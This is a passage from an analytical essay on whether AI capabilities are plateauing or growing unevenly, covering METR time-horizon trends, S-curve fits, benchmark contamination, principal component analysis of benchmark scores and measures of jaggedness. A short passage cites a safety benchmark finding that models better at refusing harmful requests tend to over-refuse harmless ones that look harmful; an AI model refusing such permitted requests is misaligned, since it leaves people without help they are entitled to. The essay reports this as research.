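| Science questions, contest mathematics and coding | About 50 to 200 minutes, or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer or a website | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla self-driving | Not directly comparable | About 20 months |
| Answering questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | None |

METR's time-horizon method doesn't suit video benchmarks because a video's length is a poor guide to how hard a question about it is. A viewer can skip to the relevant part, and a question about a long video may need only a few facts from it. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would give it a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes. METR left benchmarks out of its main results when success hardly depended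 on length.

Computer use was well behind the other office skills. In OSWorld, a computer-use benchmark, models work from images of the screen. According to Epoch AI, people completed about 73% of its tasks, with a median time of around 112 seconds, while the best system in the spring of 2025 completed 42.5%. The OSWorld paper attributed 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. That problem might have been easy to fix, but it may not explain the whole gap, because METR found similarly short time horizons on WebArena, where models could read the structure of the page.

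A large gap in time horizons can correspond to a fairly short delay. A 50-fold difference is about 5.6 doublings. If both horizons double every four months, computer use reaches any given level about 23 months after mathematics or coding, and the delay stays constant. METR estimated the delay at roughly two years.

Different doubling times have a much larger effect. Over three years, a horizon that doubles every four months grows 512-fold, while one that doubles every 20 months grows about 3.5-fold. If the two started level, the first would end up nearly 150 times as long as the second. AI would have become far more jagged, even though progress had not slowed in either domain.

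METR found no domain in which progress was clearly slower than exponential. It suggested that even abilities with horizons of seconds or minutes might reach days or weeks within five years. Going from two minutes to a 40-hour week requires about ten doublings, which would take three and a half years at the faster group's rate of one every four months. At the rate METR found for Tesla, it would take 17 years. Someone planning for the next decade might treat progress that slow much like a plateau, though it would not meet the definition of one.

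The result is good evidence that AI had not stalled in the subjects METR examined, but weaker evidence about the subjects where a plateau seems most likely. METR had very few tests with short horizons, so it could not tell whether weak abilities generally catch up or stagnate. It also noted that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, rely on skills that were mostly missing from the benchmarks.

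### Progress since 2025

In software, horizons grew beyond what the tests could reliably measure. On METR's larger suite, o3 (released in April 2025) had a horizon of 121 minutes, GPT-5 (August) had 214, and Claude Opus 4.5 (November) had 320. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The suite had too few tasks that the best models failed, so METR could no longer say how fast they were improving.

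A revised suite followed in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the abilities AI research draws on are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. The revision added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that called for judgement. METR's staff asked models to design new tests for AI systems and considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

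Wei's rule would predict this pattern, since nobody can check a test design or a philosophical argument automatically. But it only shows a difference in present ability. To show that judgement has levelled off, METR would need to run the same tasks on several generations of models and find little improvement.

Other tests measure what models can do without writing out their reasoning. *Think Fast* used results up to April 2026 to estimate time horizons under this restriction, and its median forecast was that they could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. In September, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* ran OpenAI's newest model on the same tasks and put its horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, far above the forecast. Astra did much better on abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, and on looking up facts through several linked steps. Its scores were so close to the maximum that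 the estimate is imprecise, with a full range of 8 minutes to an hour.

AI companies can measure progress on tasks from their own work, which were not designed as benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents therefore succeeded more often on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March.

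Agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, 35% when launching them, and 25% when writing the code that serves models to users. All three are computer work at the same company, so the differences can't come from a divide between office and physical work. OpenAI's breakdown does not give separate growth rates, so it can't show whether success at writing serving code is catching up with the other two.

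In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses figures of this kind from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmark trends greatly overstate progress on real work. He finds that the 80% horizon for OpenAI's research tasks grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasters had projected from METR's chart.

The choice of success rate may explain part of the disagreement. If a logistic curve passes through the middle of each of OpenAI's two bands, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. The curve flattened because agents improved more on the long tasks than on the short ones. These estimates rest on two points for each month, and the 80% figures lie well outside both bands. Researchers may also have given agents harder work as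 the agents improved. Still, Naam can be right that agents became dependable slowly, even if the length of the tasks they sometimes completed grew quickly.

Overall progress on well-defined tasks seems to have sped up at Anthropic. METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining the company's data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes their main result, that Anthropic's combined index of benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

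Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's reservations that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Outsiders also can't examine much of the case, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The result is reasonable evidence against a general slowdown by late 2026, but it can't show whether progress has stalled in abilities the index leaves out.

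### Exponential growth or an S-curve

Steady growth so far may still level off, because a logistic curve, or S-curve, looks exponential at first, is steepest at its inflection point, and then flattens. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted one to the time horizons of 15 leading models on METR's original task suite. The most recent model was GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, from November 2025. They found that the inflection point had already passed, on 6 June 2025.

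The inflection date of 6 June 2025 gives a rough estimate of where the curve would level off. The formula is h = γ / (1 + e^−x), where h is the horizon, x rises steadily with the release date and γ is the ceiling. At the inflection x is zero, so the horizon is γ/2. On METR's original suite, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025, Grok 4 had 109 in July and GPT-5 had 138 in August. A straight line from o3 to Grok 4 gives 103 minutes on 6 June, and one from o3 to GPT-5 gives 114. Doubling these figures puts the ceiling between about 205 and 230 minutes, or around three and a half hours.

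METR had already published a horizon of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on the same suite in December 2025, but the model is not among the 15 in the analysis. That estimate is weak evidence on its own, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes.

METR changed its task suite soon afterwards, so comparing later models with the ceiling requires a correction. The new tasks raised the estimates for Opus 4.5 by 11%, o3 by 29% and GPT-5 by 55%. Raising the ceiling by 55% still leaves it below six hours. Within weeks of the paper's appearance, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, roughly twice the corrected ceiling, and Mythos Preview went further. Estimates for these models are uncertain, but only a very large error would put both back under the ceiling.

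The single S-curve quickly failed as a forecast, though Ge and colleagues had not offered it as one. They wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. They objected to METR's claim that an S-curve would put the inflection point far in the future.

They also reported that the S-curve fitted past data much better. Its mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, or typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. But they had chosen the S-curve to minimise errors in minutes, while METR had minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon. Measuring errors in minutes gives nearly all the weight to the latest models. Being 10% wrong about a three-hour horizon is an error of 18 minutes, while being wrong by a factor of ten about a horizon of a few seconds is an error of less than one minute. The paper acknowledges that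 the comparison is unfair, and that each curve was judged on the same data used to fit it.

Their second model has more to offer, because it includes a reason for growth to slow. It treats a model's horizon as the product of two abilities:

h = γ₁ × b × (1 + γ₂ × r)

In this model, overall ability is the product of b, the base model's ability, and r, what training in reasoning adds. Each follows its own S-curve. Base ability reached its inflection point in November 2024, just after the first reasoning models appeared, and reasoning was expected to reach its own in June 2026. When one flattens, the other can keep the product rising, so overall growth may look exponential even though neither grows exponentially for long. Toner gives a similar account, in which pretraining slowed while reasoning took over.

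The paper also proves a simplified version for any number of technologies, all with equally steep S-curves. With three technologies, the growth rate of their product starts at three units, falls by about one as each passes its inflection point, and ends near zero. Progress then continues only if somebody finds a fourth technology. The growth rate can only fall in this version, but METR's measurements suggest it rose in 2024. The fitted model can allow for such a rise because reasoning starts late and grows at its own speed.

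The two-part model's projections were also too low, though it is harder to say by how much. They stayed close to METR's seven-month exponential until about July 2026. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes in February 2025, that trend reaches roughly three hours by February 2026, about a quarter of the value for Opus 4.6. A change of suite would explain only part of the difference. The model predicts a plateau from July onwards, but neither METR's November results nor Anthropic's index shows one. A few months is a short test, but if the model were right, growth should at least have begun to slow.

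Infobae reports METR's very uncertain estimate that about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration came from using AI in its own research. If the estimate is right, this use of AI may have arrived in time to do for progress what reasoning did in 2024. Ge and colleagues had said that their forecast depended on whether such a breakthrough would come, and that they could not tell from the curves whether it would.

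Another argument for a slowdown is based on computing power. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicts a return to a slower rate in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending. A company that raises that share from 1% to 50% of its computing budget gives reinforcement learning a 50-fold increase on top of any growth in the budget, but it can't repeat that increase. Horizons would still grow exponentially after the slowdown, though only at the earlier rate.

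METR gives two reasons for not fitting an S-curve. It has seen no sign of slowing, and when the data cover only the early part of an S-curve, small changes can greatly shift the estimated ceiling. The second reason also limits what the exponential fit can show, because data that can't locate a ceiling can't rule out a nearby one.

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of METR's results, shows the same problem without assuming a slowdown. It fitted four shapes to the logarithm of the horizon: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and a curve that levels off. All four fit the newer suite's data equally well but gave different dates for when a model would reach tasks that take a person 125 years. The straight line, which means ordinary exponential growth, gave a 95% interval of June 2031 to October 2033, and the quadratic gave July 2028 to March 2032.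 Adding the older models, back to GPT-2 in 2019, would probably make some of the shapes less likely, but the forecasts would remain much less certain than the fit to past data.

### Tests that are cheap to score

All the curves depend on which tasks people chose to test, and hard-to-check tasks are as scarce among them as in Wei's evidence. METR adds that people may tend to build benchmarks in subjects where AI is about to improve.

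Developers may even be training their models on material very similar to the test tasks. METR's original suite had only 14 tasks in the range of one to four hours, where the leading models' horizons lay for most of 2025. *How to game the METR plot* observes that the topics of these tasks are public, and that many involve cybersecurity contests or machine learning, which companies already want their models to master. Solving one or two more of these tasks could noticeably raise a model's estimated horizon. A company that was improving its coding product would get the same result, even if it had no intention of cheating.

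Transformer's *Against the METR graph* raises a related concern about the mix of tasks in the suite. Of the original 170 tasks, 66 were single steps that take a person 30 seconds or less, and only seven were the large research problems. The human times for long tasks are also poorly supported, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more in the 2026 suite and estimated the rest.

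The tasks are tidier than most work because each comes with complete instructions and a clear test of success. The human times come from people with little previous knowledge of the project. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. A program that passes every test may still be unusable if nobody else can maintain it. METR did not know whether this gap was staying at a fixed ratio, which would mean real work lags behind the benchmarks by a constant delay, or widening, which would mean progress on real work is slower.

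Chess shows how a trend in one domain can mislead when applied to others. Epoch AI reports a calculation by the researcher Tamay Besiroglu, who estimated time horizons from chess instead of software. By his estimate, chess programs in the early 1990s had horizons of hours or days, yet they could do almost nothing besides play chess. The link he assumed between chess ratings and human thinking time is speculative, and LLMs are much more general than chess programs. Even so, a growth rate measured on software can't be assumed to hold in other domains until someone measures it there.

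### Scales without equal steps

Doublings of an AI time horizon, which is measured in minutes, may not all represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, which predicted held-out results better. Difficulty for AI rose steadily with human time over most of the range but was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes.

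Nguyen and Fithian's result implies that a model that could do 3-minute tasks would need only a little more ability to do 30-minute ones, but much more to go from 30 minutes to five hours, which is also a tenfold increase. Some of the rapid growth from GPT-4's 4 minutes towards half an hour may have come from how little extra ability was needed in that range. This can't explain the growth from one hour to many, which is outside that range. The result concerns how much ability each doubling represents, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend in the horizons themselves.

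On METR's original suite, o3 solved about 66% of the tasks and Opus 4.5 about 75%, a gain of nine points, while the time horizon tripled from 94 to 289 minutes. *How to game the METR plot* reproduces the exponential trend from overall scores alone, without data on which tasks each model solved. A METR employee replied that the choice of a logistic curve was not responsible, because other curves also gave an exponential. The trend arises because task lengths are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, while scores rise at a roughly steady rate.

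So the same models have improved steadily in one unit and exponentially in another, and neither unit directly measures ability. Combined indexes such as Epoch AI's Capabilities Index have the same problem, because they convert scores on many benchmarks into one number by assuming a particular curve relating ability to success. A different curve could change the distances between models while keeping them all in the same order.

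Doubling the time between driving failures does not necessarily represent the same amount of improvement as doubling the length of the mathematics problems an AI can solve. Claims that AI is progressing five times as fast in one subject as in another therefore depend on the unit of measurement, as do many claims about acceleration.

Detecting a true standstill depends much less on the choice of scale. If successive models perform equally well on a test, with scores far below the maximum, any scale that preserves their order will show a flat line. Showing a plateau in judgement or practical work would therefore require a hard test of that work, given repeatedly to new models over several years, but not a perfect measure of ability. Nearly all the long records so far come from subjects where answers are easy to check.

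## Whether test scores reflect one ability or several

Few subjects with hard-to-check answers have long records of model performance, but many models have scores on the same tests, and the correlations between those scores are also evidence about whether progress will level off in some tasks and not others. If a single ability accounted for most of the variation in scores, progress in mathematics and code would be a fair guide to progress in subjects that nobody measures well, and a lasting stall in just one kind of task would be surprising.

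### How principal component analysis works

Principal component analysis (PCA) starts from a table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each test. To put the tests on a common scale, an analyst subtracts each test's average from its scores and divides the results by the test's standard deviation. Every test then has a variance of 1, so K tests have a total variance of K.

The analyst then gives each test a weight, with the squared weights summing to 1, and adds up each model's weighted scores. The first principal component is the weighted sum that varies most between models. The second varies most among the sums that are uncorrelated with the first, and so on. A component's share is its variance divided by K.

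If every pair among K tests has the same correlation r, the first component's share of the variance is (1 + (K − 1)r) / K. Four tests with correlations of 0.7 give 78%, and 40 such tests give 71%. Four unrelated tests still give 25%, and usually more in a small sample of models, because chance produces some correlation. A share is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the number of tests and models.

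Analysts also need a rule for deciding which components are real. Parallel analysis keeps a component only if it explains more variance than a component from random data of the same shape usually would. Kaiser's rule keeps any component with more variance than a single test. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) observes that the number of factors depends on the rule as much as on the data. It cites a study that used Kaiser's rule and a threshold for total variance, and found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks.

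### One large component and a faint second one

A general factor is a single dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests. The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed one for human intelligence in 1904, because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Epoch AI makes a similar assumption in its Capabilities Index, which combines each AI model's scores on 41 benchmarks into one number.

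Greg Burnham examined what that number leaves out in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, when the index covered 39 benchmarks. He kept benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and estimated missing scores from those of the most similar models. The first component accounted for about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, so a model's score on it is close to a plain average of the model's results. The weights included 0.30 for GPQA Diamond (hard science questions), 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) and 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Estimating missing scores this way may have enlarged the component somewhat, because it makes similar models look more alike.

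The second component was barely larger than random data would produce. It had positive weights for office work, computer use and a factory-building game, and negative weights for video, visual puzzles and very hard mathematics. A colleague of Burnham's recognised this pattern as typical of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, and Burnham named the component "Claudiness". The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

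In a separate analysis, Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the models tested on both. The median rank correlation was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for two in different categories. A coding test therefore predicts the ranking on a mathematics test almost as well as another mathematics test does.

Other teams have also found one large factor, though their estimates of its size differ. Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), estimated that it accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with 40 to 50% in typical human samples. The figure was 75% in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), which analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute reported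 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks.

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) found that two dimensions captured most of the structure in a public table of scores covering 84 models and 133 benchmarks, so a model's scores on a few tests could predict many of its other scores.

### Why a general factor is easy to find

Whenever all the correlations between tests are positive, PCA produces a first component with only positive weights, and those correlations can have almost any cause. Krakauer therefore distinguishes a general factor, which is a statistical regularity, from a general ability that causes the scores. Many critics of human intelligence research accept that there is a general factor but reject the idea of a general ability.

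Godfrey Thomson published their oldest counterexample in 1916. Suppose people have 1,000 unrelated skills and each test draws on a random 500 of them. Any two tests will share about 250 skills, so their scores will have a correlation of about 0.5. The first component of ten such tests then accounts for about 55% of the variance, more than is usual in human data, although nobody in the example has a general ability.

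A further problem is that LLM scores on different tests can correlate just because models improve over time. Krakauer found that release date alone accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variance on each of his five benchmarks. If it accounted for 60% of the variance on each of two tests, and the remaining variation was unrelated, the scores would still have a correlation of 0.6. Epoch AI gives the example of METR's time horizons, which run from a version of GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Nearly any test would put those models in the same order.

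Release dates don't fully explain the correlations. When Krakauer removed a straight-line time trend from each test's scores, all ten correlations stayed positive, averaging 0.71, and the first component's share fell only from 90% to 77%. Among models released at about the same time, those that scored higher on one test still tended to score higher on the others.

Model size is another likely cause of the correlations. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed a leaderboard of open models and concluded that the dominant factor was probably a stand-in for their number of parameters. His alternative method treats size as an influence on several separate capabilities. It removed the dominant factor and predicted scores on new benchmarks better than a method based on PCA. This weakens the case for a single ability, but the correlations are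 still real, because making a model larger does seem to improve many skills at once.

Ilić and Gignac also declined to call their factor artificial general intelligence, because they would expect such intelligence to appear in spatial tests as well as verbal ones.

Scores on different tests don't always correlate positively. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found that three factors were needed to describe the scores of 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to do worse on a test of answering harmless requests that look harmful, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. But these benchmarks measure what developers train models to be willing to do, so it is less surprising that gains on one come with losses on another.

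### Burnham's "deep" and "contingent" worlds

Burnham offers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world.

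The two worlds would produce different kinds of plateau. In a deep world, progress on different tasks should slow together when the shared ability improves more slowly. If an LLM seemed stuck at managing a university's accounts while its mathematics kept improving, the likely explanation would be that it lacked information or had poor access to the software, and correcting this should fix the problem. It would be hard to defend the claim that progress will level off in some tasks and not others.

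In a contingent world, an ability stops improving when developers can't get suitable training data for it or don't think the data is worth paying for. It would be normal for some abilities to level off while others kept improving. A general slowdown would also be a serious risk, because developers have to pay for every gain and investment might fall. Burnham doubts that there is any limit in principle to how many kinds of task developers can add to training. He expects broad progress to continue as long as growing revenue and investment fund it.

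He takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude did better on software tests than their overall index would predict, and worse on mathematics. The gap in mathematics may be closing, since Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both scored within one point of their overall index there. That could mean Anthropic worked on mathematics directly, or that general progress eventually improved mathematics too.

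*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) also focuses mainly on differences between companies. Across 34 models from ten companies, scores on a software benchmark and on GPQA Diamond had a correlation of 0.72, so either score accounts for about half the variance in the other. The slope of the relationship was 1.15 for Google's models and 0.23 for DeepSeek's. The sample averages fewer than four models per company, which is too few to estimate slopes well, but developers do seem to have some choice about which abilities to improve.

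Burnham regards heavy spending on specialised training data as stronger evidence, though he says such training might also generalise well. In the RLVR experiments, training on mathematics helped somewhat with code but did little for logic puzzles. Current LLMs are probably between the two worlds, with a shared ability that rises with scale and a good deal of skill that developers have to add subject by subject.

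Even if there were a perfect general factor, abilities could improve at very different rates. Suppose each new model gains 30 points in mathematics for every point it gains in memory. The correlation between the two scores would be 1, because standardising the scores removes the difference in speed. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a similar limit in its separate indexes for mathematics and software. Epoch scales both to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so they can't be used to compare long-term progress.

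The general factor is even weaker evidence about the many-approaches claim, because the tables contain almost only LLMs. Burnham's minimum of eight scores would exclude a chess engine, which can't take a science test. He mentions DeepMind's AlphaGo, which was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else, as a reminder that AI used to look much more contingent. The method in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* is also unreliable for a model unlike any other in the table, and a new design might well produce such a model.

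### Whether the general factor is breaking up

Krakauer argues that LLMs' abilities have begun to separate. He divided the models into four periods and ran PCA on each period's scores from the same four tests, which cover general knowledge (MMLU), school arithmetic (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH) and writing short programs (HumanEval).

| Period | Models | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
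| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

On his account, abilities rose together while every company was building larger models on more data, and stopped rising together once reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 arrived, because skill at searching for a solution became separate from skill at recalling facts. The first component was 15 times as large as the second between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 1.8 times as large in the last period.

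Four models are too few to support this conclusion. Krakauer acknowledges that he could not run a significance test with four models and four tests. When he shuffled the scores of seven models, which destroys any real relationship between the tests, about one shuffle in 20 still gave a first component explaining 64% or more of the variance. With only four models, chance would produce a share that large more often.

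Saturation could also produce the fall without any change in how abilities are related. Suppose each score is the sum of a shared ability with a variance of 9 and an unrelated part specific to that test with a variance of 1. Any two tests then have a correlation of 0.9, and the first component accounts for 92.5% of the variance in four tests. Now suppose the best models bunch together near the top of the scale, so that the variance from the shared ability falls to 1 while the test-specific variance stays at 1. The correlation falls to 0.5 and the first component's share to 62.5%. These shares are close to Krakauer's 92% and 64%, even though the tests in the example still reflect one shared ability.

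Leading models were near the maximum on several of these tests by late 2024. When scores are that high, much of the remaining difference between models comes from wrongly marked answers, the wording of prompts and luck. The earlier fall, from 92% to 80%, is based on more models, and the first component was statistically significant in both periods. But the average score on a slightly larger set of tests rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, so the same explanation could also apply to that fall.

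Krakauer also reports that abilities trade off against one another once he subtracts the general factor. Seven of the ten correlations between what remained of his five tests were negative, and the average was −0.24. Most of this follows from the subtraction itself. His first component weighted the five tests almost equally, so what was left of each model's five scores had to add up to roughly zero. Five quantities of similar size that always add up to zero have an average correlation of −1/4, even if they are pure noise.

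The pattern within those correlations is more informative. MATH correlated with GPQA Diamond (0.59) and GSM8K with HumanEval (0.53), which suggests that hard reasoning and routine execution differ a little. But parallel analysis still supported only one factor among the 156 models in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*. A fair test of Krakauer's idea would need many models released within a few months of each other and benchmarks that are hard for all of them.

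### Putting people on the same scale

Comparing LLMs with each other can't show how they differ from people. Most people find the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI easy and do little better than guessing on GPQA, while many models do well on GPQA and poorly on ARC-AGI. A single scale of ability can't explain this, because it would make the same test harder for both people and models.

A four-axis extension of the Epoch index, completed around the start of September 2026, therefore treats nine human groups as extra test-takers, from average adults to committees of experts. Each test-taker has four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄, and the expected score on a test is:

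g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d))

Here g is the score from guessing, d is the test's difficulty, and the weights a₁ to a₄ show how much the test draws on each ability. The weights can't be negative, and a strong ability can make up for a weak one. Each ability is named afterwards, based on the tests that depend almost entirely on it.

| Axis | Typical tests | Best models compared with people | Forecast |
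|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI and other visual puzzles | Probably above average adults, below experts | Level with a domain expert by spring 2027, past top performers by mid-2028 |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, chemistry and biology questions, FrontierMath | Above every human group | Already passed |
| Agentic capabilities | Long software jobs and freelance projects | About level with a skilled generalist | Past committees of experts by mid-2027 |
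| Older question-answering tests | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | People ahead, but the newest models have not taken the tests that define this axis | None |

The four-axis version predicted held-out scores much better than a one-ability version did. This is good evidence that people and LLMs differ in more than one dimension, but weaker evidence that LLMs' own abilities improve independently, because the human groups and the puzzles that people find easy both make the axes more distinct.

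People's position on the science axis may also be misleading. On a set of chemistry questions, domain experts scored 43% and the best model scored 81%. Those questions test broad recall across the field, and a chemist who can't answer them may still be much better than the model at running an experiment.

Most test-takers have never attempted most tests, so only 6% of the table contains scores. The average test-taker has about six scores, from which the model must estimate four abilities. Without further assumptions, repeated runs produced different sets of axes, so the builders added two assumptions. One fixes the order of some human groups, so that an expert is at least as good as a generalist at everything. The other is that each new release in a family, such as Claude Opus, is likely to improve on the last.

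The assumption about new releases is a particular problem when looking for a plateau. Test scores can outweigh it, but when a model has few scores, some of its apparent improvement comes from the assumption. The builders reduced this problem by excluding from their forecasts most models whose abilities they could not estimate well.

Even with both assumptions, only six of ten runs produced the dates in the table. The other four fitted the data equally well but put the best models below the average adult on puzzles and close to passing every human group on long tasks. The forecasts also extend recent growth in a straight line, so they assume that progress will continue and can't be used as evidence that it will.

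### A single number for jaggedness

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind take the comparison with people in a different direction and measure how uneven a model is. For each task, they subtract the human average μ from the model's score x and divide by the human standard deviation σ:

z = (x − μ) / σ

They then cap z at a chosen limit, for which they suggest 3, so that anything above 3 counts as 3 and anything below −3 counts as −3. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the capped values across N tasks:

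J = √( (1/N) × Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² )

The index is zero for a model that is one standard deviation better than people at everything, and also for a model that is one standard deviation worse at everything. The worked example uses the AIME 2025 mathematics contest and the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI-1.

| Model | Mathematics (z) | Visual puzzles (z) | Average | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
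| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With two tasks, the index is half the gap between their scores. For Gemini 2.5 Pro that is (1.99 + 1.02) / 2, or 1.50 after rounding. Gemini 3 Pro improved at both tasks but much more at the puzzles, so it became smoother. Morris and colleagues use the figures to illustrate the method and do not endorse the two benchmarks.

A test's maximum score can also affect the index. AIME has 15 questions and people in the baseline averaged 6.24, with a standard deviation of 3.5, so a perfect score gives a z of only 2.50. Gemini 3 Pro, at 14.25, had almost no room left to improve. A perfect score on the puzzles gives a z of 1.57. A model that answered everything correctly on both tests would have an index of 0.47, and further gains in ability could not change it.

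The baselines also differ, because the mathematics baseline comes from people who entered a selective contest. Compared with ordinary adults, both Gemini models would probably be much further ahead in mathematics and would look more jagged.

The cap creates a larger problem for models far above human level. If a model is 4 standard deviations above people at visual reasoning and 20 above at mathematics, the cap reduces both values to 3, and the index is zero. Without the cap it would be 8. The index is also zero for any number of tasks once the model is at least 3 standard deviations above people on all of them. Visual reasoning could stop improving at 4 while mathematics kept rising, and the index would stay at zero, the value for a perfectly smooth model.

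Morris and colleagues acknowledge that the cap is somewhat arbitrary. They included it so that one extreme score, on something like arithmetic, would not outweigh the rest. That is a reasonable choice for finding tasks where AI still does worse than people. The separate, uncapped z values over time would be more useful than the index for assessing the uneven-plateau claim.

### The ability profile in a definition of AGI

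*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores ten abilities separately. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The abilities come from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of factor analysis of human test scores. Each ability is worth up to 10 points, for a maximum total of 100.

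| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Seven of the ten abilities improved. Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep new information from recent experience, such as the plot of a story, a user's correction or the steps of a procedure. Mollick used this weakness as his main example of slow growth. The retrieval score covers a separate problem, which is how fluently a model draws on what it knows and how well it avoids making things up.

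Two models are too few to establish a plateau, and a score of zero may hide improvement in some of the skills a task requires. GPT-5 already has full marks in mathematics, so further progress there wouldn't raise the score. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the published profile doesn't show whether memory storage has changed since GPT-5.

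The ten categories also describe how abilities divide in people. LLM scores don't clearly divide in the same way, and some of the largest gains in the table may have a common source. The profile is still useful because it names abilities that popular benchmarks leave out, such as remembering information from one day to the next. A general factor extracted from tests of science, mathematics and code can't show that a model lacks this ability.

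*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to this total because a plain average lets strong abilities compensate for missing ones. It uses a power mean instead, which scores each ability as a fraction x between 0 and 1, averages x^p across the abilities, and raises the result to the power 1/p. With p = 1 this is the plain average, and GPT-5 gets 57%. With p = 0.5 it gets 49%. As p approaches zero, the result becomes the geometric mean, which is zero for any model that scores zero on any ability. As in Coey's model of a job, the plain average suits work that people can easily divide, while the lower figures seem more realistic for a job that one worker has to do alone over several months.

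## Mathematical arguments about whether one learner can be best at everything

People arguing about specialised AI have turned to mathematics as well as test scores, because a proof can cover every model of a certain kind, including ones that haven't been built and so can't be tested. They most often cite the no free lunch theorem.

### The no free lunch theorem

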